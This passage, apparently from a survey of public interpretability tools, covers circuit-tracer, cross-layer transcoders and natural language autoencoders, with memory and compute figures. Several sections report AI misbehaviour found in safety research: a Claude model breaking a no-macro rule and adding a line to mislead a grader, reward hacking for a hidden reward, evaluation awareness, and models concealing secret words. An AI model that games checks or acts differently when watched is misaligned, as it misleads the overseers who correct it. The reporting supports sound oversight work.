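model = ReplacementModel.from_pretrained("google/gemma-2-2b", "gemma")
graph = attribute(model, "The capital of the state containing Dallas is")
```

The first line loads the model with its transcoders. The second traces back from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if those cover 95 percent of the probability. Earlier open tools also required a dataset and a measure of success, but circuit-tracer needs only a prompt.

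By default, circuit-tracer loads the model as a TransformerLens `HookedTransformer`, so a researcher can use all the usual hooks on it. The TransformerLens developers plan to remove that class, and circuit-tracer will have to change when they do. Circuit-tracer can use nnsight instead, but that option is slower and still experimental.

A model's transcoders are often much larger than the model, so circuit-tracer keeps their decoders on disk and loads them only when needed. Gemma 2 2B then fits on a free online GPU with 15 GB of memory. Hanna and colleagues could trace models with up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion in earlier open work. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that generating a graph took a few seconds for the smallest Qwen3 model and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter one. These graphs covered only the 7,500 most influential features,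 which can have up to 28 million pairwise connections.

Neuronpedia lets people make graphs without writing code. They had made almost 5,000 by mid-June, according to Lin, and over 7,000 by early August. They made more than twice as many in the first two weeks as in the next eight, so many of the first users were probably just curious.

### Two independent versions

EleutherAI wrote its own graph library, Attribute. Goodfire wrote another for internal use and tested it on a problem with a partly known answer. The prompt was "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 11. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small with 589,824 features, which matched the model's next token 59 percent of the time.

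In 2023 Hanna and two colleagues had found neurons that suppress years before the war's start and promote later ones. Goodfire's graph also led to features for large numbers, but some behaved differently from the neurons. One promoted roughly the same end years whatever the start year, so it could favour 1762 for a war that began in 1790. Another worked only for wars that began between 1706 and 1714, and promoted end years from about 1710 to 1730.

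Several such features, each covering part of the range, could together produce the right behaviour, and anyone who looked at only one would get the wrong idea of how GPT-2 compares years. The difference could also come from the CLT, which may divide the computation differently from how the model does.

### What the five organisations found

In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode Research published a joint report on circuit tracing. Four teams had split the work of training and comparing eleven types of transcoder. They ran most of the tests on GPT-2 and some on Llama 3.2 1B.

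CLTs generally gave better replacement scores than per-layer transcoders, even with the same number of parameters. Lindsey and colleagues describe the per-layer versions as worse, but not dramatically so. Anthropic had reported a larger gap in one example from its 18-layer model, where the graph scored 0.61 with a CLT and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders. Both had 10 million features, but the CLT had many more parameters.

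The groups hoped that skip connections, which handle the simple linear part of an MLP's work, would provide some of the CLT's benefit with less compute. The connections reduced reconstruction error but did not improve replacement scores on GPT-2. The groups suspect that the connections also pass on errors from earlier layers. On Llama, transcoders with skip connections had some advantage over ordinary per-layer transcoders, but CLTs were still better.

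End-to-end finetuning also gave a mixed result. The groups took trained transcoders for GPT-2 and trained them further to make the whole replacement model's predictions match GPT-2's. The KL divergence between the predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, so the replacement model imitated GPT-2 better. But the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705, which means the graphs traced slightly less of the computation back to the prompt. The groups did not pursue the idea, though they think a different balance between the training goals might work.

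In both experiments, a transcoder improved on an obvious measure without producing better graphs. Researchers who want good graphs therefore have to generate graphs and score them, which takes more work than checking the training loss.

The groups had more success with sparsity. They recommend training a transcoder with 5 to 10 times as many active features as the researcher wants in the end, then pruning the graph. A researcher who wants 20 features per token would train with 100 to 200. This gave better scores at the same final size than training for 20 from the start.

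### Why cross-layer transcoders need so much memory

A feature in a per-layer transcoder needs one decoder vector, the direction it writes to its own layer's output. A CLT feature needs a separate vector for its own layer and each later one, so a CLT for a model with L layers needs L(L+1)/2 decoder matrices instead of L. For Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, that is 136 instead of 16. Doubling the number of layers roughly quadruples the number of CLT decoder matrices.

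Training takes several times more memory than storing the trained parameters, because Adam, the usual training algorithm, keeps two running averages for every parameter. The five groups could store the parameters in 16 bits, but training generally became unstable unless they kept Adam's averages in 32 bits. The table gives the resulting sizes for Llama 3.2 1B with 65,536 features per layer.

| | One per-layer transcoder | Per-layer transcoders for all 16 layers | Cross-layer transcoder |
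|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.27 billion | 4.3 billion | 20.4 billion |
| Weights (16-bit) | 0.5 GB | 8.6 GB | 41 GB |
| Adam's averages (32-bit) | 2.1 GB | 34 GB | 163 GB |

A student can train per-layer transcoders one at a time on a single consumer GPU. The layers of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) must be trained together, which would take over 200 GB of GPU memory before counting gradients or data. The language model takes only about 2.5 GB. With the same number of features per layer, a CLT for the 126-layer Llama 3.1 405B would have about 8.7 trillion parameters.

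The groups could sometimes save memory by storing Adam's averages in 8 bits, and they had some success with a version of Adam that keeps only one average per parameter. They also tried sharing decoder weights between features. None of these variants beat an ordinary CLT, though one with skip connections did about as well as a CLT with the same number of parameters.

### Sharding and sparse kernels

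Most groups have to shard a CLT across several GPUs. Usually each GPU holds some of the features and calculates their contribution to every layer's output. The GPUs then add up their results, which for Llama 3.2 1B means combining 16 × 2,048 = 32,768 numbers per token. Ameisen and colleagues calculate that, for the same amount of computation, a CLT multiplies the network traffic per GPU by the number of layers in the model. Sharding can still work well inside one server, but slow connections between servers can severely reduce the speed.

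EleutherAI's training library splits the decoder by output rather than by feature. Each GPU predicts a slice of the output, so the GPUs only have to exchange the active features. If 64 features were active in each layer, the GPUs would exchange 1,024 positions and 1,024 strengths per token, a sixteenth as many numbers. In a test on four A40 GPUs, the library reached 47.8 percent of the theoretical computing speed, compared with 40 percent for splitting by feature.

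Sparse kernels are GPU programs that save computing time by skipping inactive features. In one test, only 128 of 524,288 features were active for each token, so ordinary matrix multiplication would have spent almost all its time multiplying by zero. Kernels from OpenAI and Meta took 0.84 seconds for the decoding step. One of PyTorch's built-in sparse formats took 0.87 seconds, but another took 8.35, so the choice of format mattered far more than having a specialised kernel. The public software was ahead of Anthropic's published method in this respect, because the system Anthropic described that March did not use sparse kernels.

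Draye and colleagues combined several of these techniques in CLT-Forge, which switches to sparse decoding during training once few enough features are active. They trained the CLT in the table on 300 million tokens in 17 hours, using one server with eight H100 GPUs. They believe theirs is the first open-source library to do this for a model with a billion parameters, although the joint report had already come with EleutherAI's library and finished CLTs for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B.

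Training a CLT takes much more compute for larger models. Ameisen and colleagues estimate 210 H100-hours for a CLT with 2 million features on Gemma 2 2B, or about 26 hours on an eight-GPU server. For Gemma 2 9B, with 5 million features and three times as much text, they estimate 3,844 H100-hours, or 20 days on the same server. These figures exclude failed runs, and the five groups found that the settings needed careful tuning. The language model also has to process the training text first, and storing the activations from every layer can take over 100 TB.

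### Small models and unexplained steps

The five groups acknowledge that the mechanisms they found in small models were often less "exciting" than those in Haiku. One Haiku study examined a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" became active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Suppressing them changed the last word of that line, which suggests that the model had planned its rhyme. Researchers using public tools can study this behaviour only in models that have it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* applies circuit-tracer to Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Its main conclusion is that this kind of planning emerges as models get larger.

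Even with Haiku, researchers gained satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases were the successes. Some of the failures were due to error nodes, which nobody can interpret or trace to their origins. In one case, a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled capital letters, and Claude refused. The researchers couldn't find out what had triggered the refusal because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The five groups ran into the same problem on open models.

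A graph also covers only one prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not how it adds numbers in general. Other researchers have found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. But attribution graphs of addition contain many separate features for particular combinations of digits, like entries in a lookup table. Someone would have to compare many graphs to find the general method, and even then might miss the helix, because the transcoder may have split it into separate features.

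*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* raises a more basic objection. In a toy model whose workings the researchers knew, a CLT could produce the right output by replacing a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps, so the graph hid the real computation. The usual penalty on active features can encourage this, because a shorter explanation may need fewer active features. The researchers also found preliminary signs of the same problem in real language models.

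The short paths that make CLT graphs easy to read can also leave out interactions between layers. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other across layers, but the CLT graph omitted this reinforcement. Ameisen and colleagues recognised the risk and tested how well their replacement model predicted the effects of interventions. Its predictions were reasonably good one layer later but much worse over many layers. A researcher with both kinds of transcoder can compare their graphs, and should be wary of a conclusion that depends on the CLT alone.

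### Adding attention

The original method shows what information attention moved between tokens, but not why the model attended to those tokens, so it can leave out the most interesting step. In a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, Haiku's graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that activates on text following "(b)", but didn't show how the model had recognised 1945 as the right year.

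Attention is harder to trace because each attention score multiplies a query from one token by a key from another. If the query and key are each a sum of 100 features, the score has 10,000 terms, one for every pair. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns through these pairs and adds the results to attribution graphs. Anthropic published this extension on July 31, 2025, and the joint report a week later noted that nobody had yet reproduced it on open models.

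OpenMOSS, the Fudan University group behind Llama Scope, has since built a public alternative. It replaces the attention layers as well as the MLPs, using a trained component called Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention). Like a transcoder, Lorsa has many units, only a few of which are active at a time. Lin and colleagues announced in April 2026 that visitors to Neuronpedia could make these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, and gave a new version of the Dallas graph as an example.

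Lorsa units appear as triangles and transcoder features as circles. Selecting a Lorsa unit shows which features at both positions contributed most to the attention score, individually and in pairs. Users can therefore see why the model attended to "Dallas", which the first public graphs couldn't show. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lists only this model, so researchers who want to trace attention in a larger one would have to train the replacement layers themselves.

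### Models and prompts in 2026

Other groups have begun to train transcoders. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025), a study from Meta, uses Top-K transcoders for a Llama chat model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers made a graph for each step of the model's written reasoning and looked for patterns that distinguish faulty steps from sound ones. In April 2026 circuit-tracer added support for these transcoders, so outsiders can now make the same kind of graph. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to a Gemma 3 model that accepts images as well as text. Its researchers trained their own transcoders but relied on human experts to work out the final circuits. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes grouping features automatically to reduce this manual work.

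The largest model with listed support is Gemma 3 27B, which uses per-layer transcoders from Google's Gemma Scope 2. The PyPI page for *circuit-tracer* 0.5.0 also lists a CLT for OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss. A contributor uploaded that package from a separate copy of the project's code. Listed models can still be hard to trace. Gemma 3 27B requires the experimental nnsight option, and its transcoders with 262,000 features per layer would need about 350 GB at 16 bits, compared with 54 GB for the model itself. Hanna and colleagues reported tests only on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

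Prompt length is a tighter limit for most users. In August 2025 Neuronpedia accepted prompts of at most 64 tokens, or a few sentences, although Lin expected to raise the limit soon. The library has no stated token limit, but by default it keeps at most 7,500 features. That averages 117 per token on a 64-token prompt but would be less than one per token on a 10,000-token reasoning transcript, so a researcher would have to trace a short passage at a time or accept a graph with most of the features missing.

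## Natural language autoencoders: a lab method released with code and weights

Only an expert can read an attribution graph, and each graph covers only a short prompt. On May 7, 2026, Anthropic published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), which introduces the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a system that describes an activation in ordinary English. Anthropic released code and trained NLAs for open-weight models together with the paper, whereas outsiders had waited two months for circuit-tracer.

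### Two models and a round trip

A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. The verbalizer turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor turns those paragraphs back into an activation. Training rewards descriptions that let the reconstructor rebuild the original activation. It can't reward accuracy directly because nobody knows the correct description of an activation.

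Both models start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer's prompt contains an instruction to explain a vector and a placeholder token. The software puts the activation in the placeholder's position, and the verbalizer generates its answer as usual. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It processes the explanation, and a small trained component converts its final activation into a prediction of the original activation.

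If h is the original activation, z the explanation and R(z) the reconstruction, training minimises

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

This is the reconstruction goal of an SAE, with text in place of a list of feature strengths. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation, so guessing the average every time would give an FVE of 0, and a perfect reconstruction would give 1. If guessing the average had an error of 0.5 and the NLA had an error of 0.15, the FVE would be 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

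Training has a warm start followed by reinforcement learning:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages that stop at random points and lists the features a language model would probably use to predict what comes next.
2. The verbalizer learns to write these lists from the activations at the stopping points, and the reconstructor learns to predict the activations from the lists. This usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.
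3. For each new activation, the verbalizer writes several explanations. Each one earns a reward of −‖h − R(z)‖², and training makes the better ones more likely.
4. The reconstructor takes a training step on the same explanations, and the process returns to step 3.

The finished NLAs for Claude had an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

The objective doesn't require readable English. In early experiments without the warm start, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. The final method also penalises the verbalizer for moving too far from its warm-start version. To check for a hidden code, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

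### Testing descriptions without an answer key

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first returned to the rhyming couplet about a rabbit, this time with Claude Opus 4.6. At the line break after "grab it", the explanations already mentioned "rabbit". The researchers edited the explanations to describe a mouse, with a matching rhyme. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to Claude's activation. Claude then switched to the new rhyme about half the time, sometimes in an odd sentence, so the explanations had some connection to what the model did next.

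They also compared NLAs for three Claude models on five tasks, such as identifying properties of the text from an explanation alone. Scores improved during training, though some gains were small. On the classification task, the Opus 4.6 score rose from 83 to 86 percent. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tasks, so the scores are a better measure of training progress than of usefulness.

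Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran a harder test on Qwen3-8B, an open model. They asked it for facts such as an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen answered more accurately from explanations of its own activations than from the essay itself. This advantage may be limited to weaker models, since the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better than Qwen from the text alone. The verbalizer could also be adding inferences that go beyond what the activation contains.

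Anthropic's main use for NLAs is in safety tests. A model may behave well in a test because it has recognised the test, and it may not mention this in its written reasoning. The researchers took 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the response if any of the 50 explanations referred to an evaluation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research, gives these rates for Opus 4.6:

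| Material | Flagged by the NLA |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems | 26% |
| A test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Real conversations on Claude.ai | under 1% |

The percentages depend on the arbitrary choice of 50 tokens, so they are more useful for comparisons than as estimates of how often Claude recognised a test. In a test involving blackmail, the NLA flagged fewer responses than the researchers did by reading what Claude wrote. The sample often missed the relevant sentence, and even explanations of the tokens next to that sentence didn't mention a test.

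In another experiment, an AI auditor investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to misbehave. The model put chocolate in recipes, for instance, because it had learned from documents about an invented study that the systems grading its answers preferred this. Without access to the training data, an auditor with an NLA identified the underlying cause 12 to 15 percent of the time, compared with less than 3 percent for auditors with other tools. When the auditor could search the pretraining text that contained the invented study, it did well without an NLA, and adding one gave no benefit.

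### Confabulated explanations

NLAs often invent details. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Qwen 2.5 7B. The source text gave the performer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly described a passage about someone's real name, but called him Kristopher Ellis and then gave two other wrong names.

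Lek and colleagues, who work at universities in Switzerland and the Netherlands and at IBM, tested all four NLAs that Anthropic released. They had a language model split each explanation into separate claims and check them against the source text. In another test, the model had to pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates, using only the explanation.

| Model | Text properties identified | Continuation identified | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
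|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

The last column includes any claim that the source text neither states nor implies. That presumably covers correct guesses about the next sentence, so the share of claims that are false may be considerably lower. Still, a reader can't assume that a specific name or quotation in an explanation is accurate.

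Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem lies in the training goal, because a sentence can identify an activation even if it describes it wrongly. For example, if the source text is about the records of Korea's Joseon dynasty, an explanation that names a particular Joseon king could help the reconstructor even if the king never appears in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some evidence for this when they deleted claims one at a time. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction most, but deleting false claims on a related subject damaged it more than deleting unrelated ones.

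More training doesn't seem to reduce false claims. In Anthropic's tests, their rate stayed roughly flat during training. Lek and colleagues repeated the method on three open models and found that confabulation rose by up to 11 percentage points as reconstruction improved. The two groups used different models and judges, which may explain why their results differ.

Bazzani and Mossing have proposed improvements, as have Lek and colleagues, who noticed that the original reward can ignore useful information. If an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, an explanation that rules out up and down is informative, but it doesn't improve the reconstructor's best single guess, because left and right average to zero. Lek and colleagues' version, Flow-NLA, models the whole range of activations that fit an explanation. In their tests on Gemma 3 12B, 60.8 percent of the claims in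 Flow-NLA's explanations were unsupported or contradicted, compared with 77.8 percent for the original method, and the explanations were about equally informative.

Bazzani and Mossing had a language model reward true claims and penalise false ones. When they did this throughout training, the verbalizer learned to be vague. A description of a Korean-language event, for example, became an "academic event or presentation announcement". Applying the extra reward only for the last 50 steps made the claims more accurate with little loss of detail.

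Anthropic's researchers read explanations for their general themes and give more weight to claims that recur across several tokens. They also try to confirm important findings by another method, which requires more access to the model than an explanation provides.

### What it takes to use one

Anthropic released its training code and four trained pairs of models. Hugging Face hosts all eight, and kitft's *NLA Models* lists them by size and layer. The table gives the estimated memory their weights need at 16 bits per number.

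| Model under study | Layer read | Verbalizer | Reconstructor | Verbalizer alone | Model and both parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20 | 8 billion | 5 billion | 16 GB | 42 GB |
| Gemma 3 12B | 32 | 12 billion | 8 billion | 24 GB | 64 GB |
| Gemma 3 27B | 41 | 27 billion | 19 billion | 54 GB | 146 GB |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 71 billion | 47 billion | 142 GB | 378 GB |

A researcher can save memory by caching the activations first, unloading the original model and then loading the verbalizer. The reconstructor is needed only to score explanations or turn edited text into an intervention. A single 80 GB GPU can therefore read activations from the three smaller models, and it has room for the weights of all the parts for the two smallest. The model card for kitft's *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av* lists an FVE of 0.752 for the Qwen pair and names its two public training datasets. The model's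 Apache licence allows people to modify and redistribute it.

People without a GPU can use Neuronpedia, which hosts the public interface. Lin and Chanin (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders* that the website and API offered only the Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B pairs at that point. By default, each user could make 120 explanation requests an hour, for up to 16 tokens each. At most 1,920 tokens could therefore be explained an hour, and a full 10,000-token transcript would take more than five hours. Repeating Anthropic's test for evaluation awareness, with 50 tokens per response, would require at least four requests per response and cover at most 30 responses an hour.

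NLAs are slow even on private hardware. Anthropic's verbalizers write about 500 tokens for every activation, or about five million for that 10,000-token transcript. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover longer transcripts in full. Bazzani and Mossing tried explaining the average activation over a stretch of text. This made it easier to detect that Qwen had invented a fact, because the evidence was spread over several tokens, but harder to detect a secret word that was clearest at a single token.

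A released NLA can also work on a fine-tuned model. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models that other researchers had fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and gave the difference to the verbalizer, which recovered the word for most of the models. A group that fine-tunes one of the four supported models could therefore try the existing NLA before training another.

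### What it takes to train one

To train an NLA for a different model, a group needs the model's weights, a large collection of text, descriptions for the warm start and enough GPUs to train two language models together. The descriptions usually come from a strong commercial model. Bazzani and Mossing used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write half a million of them, covering five positions in each of 100,000 documents. During reinforcement learning, the verbalizer then generated about a million more explanations (500 steps, 256 activations per step and eight explanations per activation).

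Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the NLA for Gemma 3 27B for 1.5 days on two servers with eight H100 GPUs each, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. This took 576 H100-hours, about 15 percent of Anthropic's estimate for a cross-layer transcoder on the much smaller Gemma 2 9B. The figure excludes the warm start and any failed runs. The NLA also reads only one layer.

Small reproductions cost far less. FriendliAI's *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av* page describes an outside developer's version for Qwen 2.5 7B that took 9.5 hours on one H100 and cost about $25. The developer trained small add-on matrices instead of all the weights, and used warm-start descriptions from Anthropic's released NLA. At the same hourly price, the GPU time for Gemma 3 27B would cost about $1,500. A university group could afford that, though it would still have to get a multi-GPU training run working.

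Others have succeeded at the larger size too. ceselder's *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)* page reports that an outsider's NLA for a newer model went from an FVE of 53 percent to about 78 percent in 800 steps. The developer also published the intermediate versions and guessed that the one from step 300 might be the most useful. Bazzani and Mossing's tests support preferring an earlier version. After the first 100 steps, explanations became worse at revealing a book's historical period or the method behind a mathematical answer, while reconstruction kept improving.

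### Two investigations of Claude

Outsiders can copy the method, but they can't repeat Anthropic's investigations of its own models. In one investigation, Claude Mythos Preview was given a training task whose instructions prohibited macros. It used one anyway and added the line `No_macro_used=True` to its script. Its output never mentioned a grader, but the NLA explanations described the line as a way to mislead one.

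The explanations are strong evidence only if they describe Claude's motives more reliably than they describe names and quotations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on Opus 4.6 in a simpler case. They asked for an odd number, while a formula in the system prompt rewarded even ones. Claude almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations, used the reconstructor to turn the edit into an intervention, and got more odd numbers. This suggests an NLA can pick up a belief about rewards that affects the answer, but it doesn't confirm the reading of the Mythos transcript. The experiment also doesn't appear to work through Anthropic's public API, so outsiders may be unable to reproduce even the behaviour.

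The second investigation has better independent support. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In a Russian example, the prompt mentioned vodka, but the explanations referred to Russian before that word appeared. Claude still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". Across five transcripts in five languages, the explanations mentioned the language of the answer well before Claude wrote in it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

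The researchers suspected faulty training data, and later found examples that paired a prompt translated into English with an answer still in the original language. An outsider would have needed Claude's activations, an early version of the model and its training data to do the same. Open weights solve only part of this problem, because a full investigation would also require the developer to publish intermediate versions and training data.

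### Anthropic's interpretability work in 2026

Anthropic now uses NLAs alongside SAEs in its regular safety audits. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026), researchers usually use SAEs to identify the important features active in a worrying transcript, then use those features to monitor other transcripts or build attribution graphs. For the Opus 4.6 system card, the safety report that accompanied the model, they compared contrasting prompts to isolate relevant groups of features.

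Sorting through SAE features takes a lot of time. If 50 features are active on each token, an answer of 1,000 tokens produces 50,000 feature activations. Participants in the Anthropic Fellows programme tried averaging the residual stream over a whole conversational turn and training an SAE on the averages, which would reduce the count to 50 for the whole answer. In one example, the model answered a number puzzle incorrectly. An ordinary SAE's strongest features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE's strongest feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

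A language model chose the turn-averaged features as the better description of the whole turn 77 percent of the time. But it identified the right turn out of ten only 74 percent of the time using those features, compared with 95 percent using the ordinary SAE's. Averaging makes a transcript quicker to review but loses specific details.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on December 3, 2026, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to break models down into understandable parts and explain how those parts interact. Over the previous year, it had turned towards work that could help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now concentrates on monitoring misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on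 how models think and generalise.

Lindsey gives two practical reasons for the change. First, newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so researchers may miss problems if they read only the output. Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI had reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Second, AI systems had been involved in real incidents, including cyberattacks on people and computer systems, and investigators wanted to know what had led the models to act.

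NLAs may be less useful for finding causes than for finding hidden content. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether explanations could reveal if a wrong answer was caused by a misleading hint or by ordinary confusion. Performance stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and none of their changes to the method helped much. They also cite a study in which several activation-based tools, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. For questions like these, an investigator may learn more by changing the prompt and running the model again, as the researchers did with vodka and champagne.

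Some of Anthropic's interpretability research does not depend on Claude. The Fellows trained their turn-averaged SAEs on Qwen 2.5 7B, and Bazzani and Mossing released their code for Qwen3-8B. The Fellows' neuron studies of November 2026 also used open-weight models. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present another Fellows project, an improved Jacobian Lens, with code, trained lenses and a Neuronpedia demonstration on Qwen3.6-27B. Outsiders can check and extend all this work without access to Claude. Such work can also influence Anthropic's own work on Claude. Kit Fraser-Taliente invented the NLA while he was a Fellow, and Anthropic later used it in its audits of Claude.

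## Does the tooling gap hold back academic research?

Outside researchers waited two to three years for a public service that could do on a large model what Anthropic's Garçon did. The wait for software has since become much shorter. Anthropic released natural language autoencoders (NLAs) in May 2026, on the day it described them. It is harder to tell whether the earlier wait held back academic research much, because academics may have lacked GPUs or had good reasons to study small models.

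### Six cases compared

Labs rarely say when they first had a working tool, so each delay in the table starts from the lab's first public description of it. The real delays were presumably longer.

| What the lab had | Public counterpart | Delay | Largest model served | Who built and maintains it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garçon (Anthropic, 2021) | TransformerLens | Up to a year | Whatever fits on one machine | Neel Nanda; later Bryce Meyer and Jonah Larson |
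| Garçon (Anthropic, 2021) | nnsight and NDIF | Two to three years | DeepSeek R1, 671 billion parameters | Northeastern University, with US government funding |
| SAE training systems (Anthropic and Google DeepMind) | SAELens for training, Gemma Scope for finished SAEs | About a year for SAELens, none for Gemma Scope | Gemma 3 27B, in Gemma Scope 2 | Joseph Bloom, David Chanin and others; Google DeepMind |
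| Neuron viewer (OpenAI, 2023) | Neuronpedia | A few months | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Johnny Lin's team, with grants |
| Attribution graphs (Anthropic, March 2025) | circuit-tracer | Two months | Gemma 3 27B | Anthropic Fellows, with Decode Research |
| NLAs (Anthropic, May 2026) | Anthropic's own code and trained NLAs | None | Llama 3.3 70B | Anthropic; Neuronpedia hosts the website |

The table leaves out pyvene and nnterp because neither is known to copy a particular lab tool.

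TransformerLens was an independent rebuild, so Nanda needed nobody's permission to write it. Outsiders then had to maintain it, and at least three people have led that work in four years. NDIF is a shared service that gives researchers hardware as well as code, but it depends on a public grant and has only one server big enough for its largest models. Google DeepMind gave away Gemma Scope as a finished product. It paid for computing that few universities could have afforded, but did not release the data system it used.

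Circuit-tracer and the NLAs came out fastest because Anthropic helped release them, so outsiders can't count on the same speed next time. But they might not have to wait long even without a lab's help, because EleutherAI and Goodfire each rebuilt circuit tracing within about five months.

The tooling gap also includes a difference in model size, which the delays don't measure. Anthropic applies attribution graphs and NLAs to its own commercial models, while the largest models covered by the public versions have 27 and 70 billion parameters. A university researcher can now get a new method almost immediately, but can only use it on models well behind the frontier.

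### What the survey of 184 papers counted

The main numerical evidence that outsiders study weak models comes from the developers of nnsight, who had an interest in promoting their tool. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues started with the 411 works cited in a 2024 survey of interpretability research. They narrowed these to 184 by removing surveys, tutorials, works without model experiments, papers from before 2019, and papers that used only closed, custom or non-transformer models.

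For each paper, they looked up the MMLU score of the largest open model it studied. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and guessing gives a score of 25 percent. A few models, mostly old ones, had no score, so they estimated one from models of similar size.

In 60.6 percent of the papers published since February 2023, when Meta released its first Llama models, the largest model studied scored below 40 percent, although much better open models existed by then. In 2019–2020, the median open model released was 2.7 times as large as the median model studied, and in 2024 it was 10.3 times as large. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that engineering and infrastructure may be part of the reason.

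The 40 percent line is a poor test of that inference. From July 2023, researchers could exceed it with Llama 2 7B, whose weights take up about 14 GB. Anyone who could run an older, weaker model of the same size could run Llama 2 7B on the same GPU, so hardware doesn't explain why some stayed below it. Software might explain it, because someone had to add each new architecture to TransformerLens by hand.

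Timing probably explains some of it too. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, surveyed 229 authors and found that a typical project took about four months. Peer review adds several more months. The source survey appeared in spring 2024, so a good share of the papers dated after February 2023 must have begun before that month.

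The sample has other biases. Papers that a survey cites for introducing a method may favour small models, since people usually try a method on those first. The sizes of released models come from a database of notable AI systems, which probably leaves out many small releases and so exaggerates the gap. Counting only the largest model in each paper has the opposite effect, because it makes the models studied look larger than they typically were.

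These figures are out of date, and no later survey seems to have repeated the count. The survey's main measure would also no longer work. For example, *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count characters, covers Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, all run in TransformerLens on a single 48 GB GPU. All of these models score above 40 percent on MMLU, so the measure would show no problem, even though the largest open models now have a trillion or more parameters.

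A better test would be to compare papers that use nnsight or NDIF with similar papers that don't, though nobody seems to have done this. If software and hardware had been the main obstacles, the papers that use these tools should study much larger models.

### GPUs, habit and the right size of model

Academic researchers have few GPUs. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, cite a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four at a time, and 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing. Hao and colleagues also found a median of four GPUs in papers on large general-purpose models accepted at eight conferences. They found no significant difference in GPU count between academic and industrial authors, but companies dominated in total computing speed.

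The figure of four GPUs may be too low. Only about one paper in six said how many GPUs were used, and when Hao and colleagues compared 140 papers with answers from their authors, 46 percent of those authors had used more GPUs than their paper said. The industrial papers also cover only the work that companies chose to publish.

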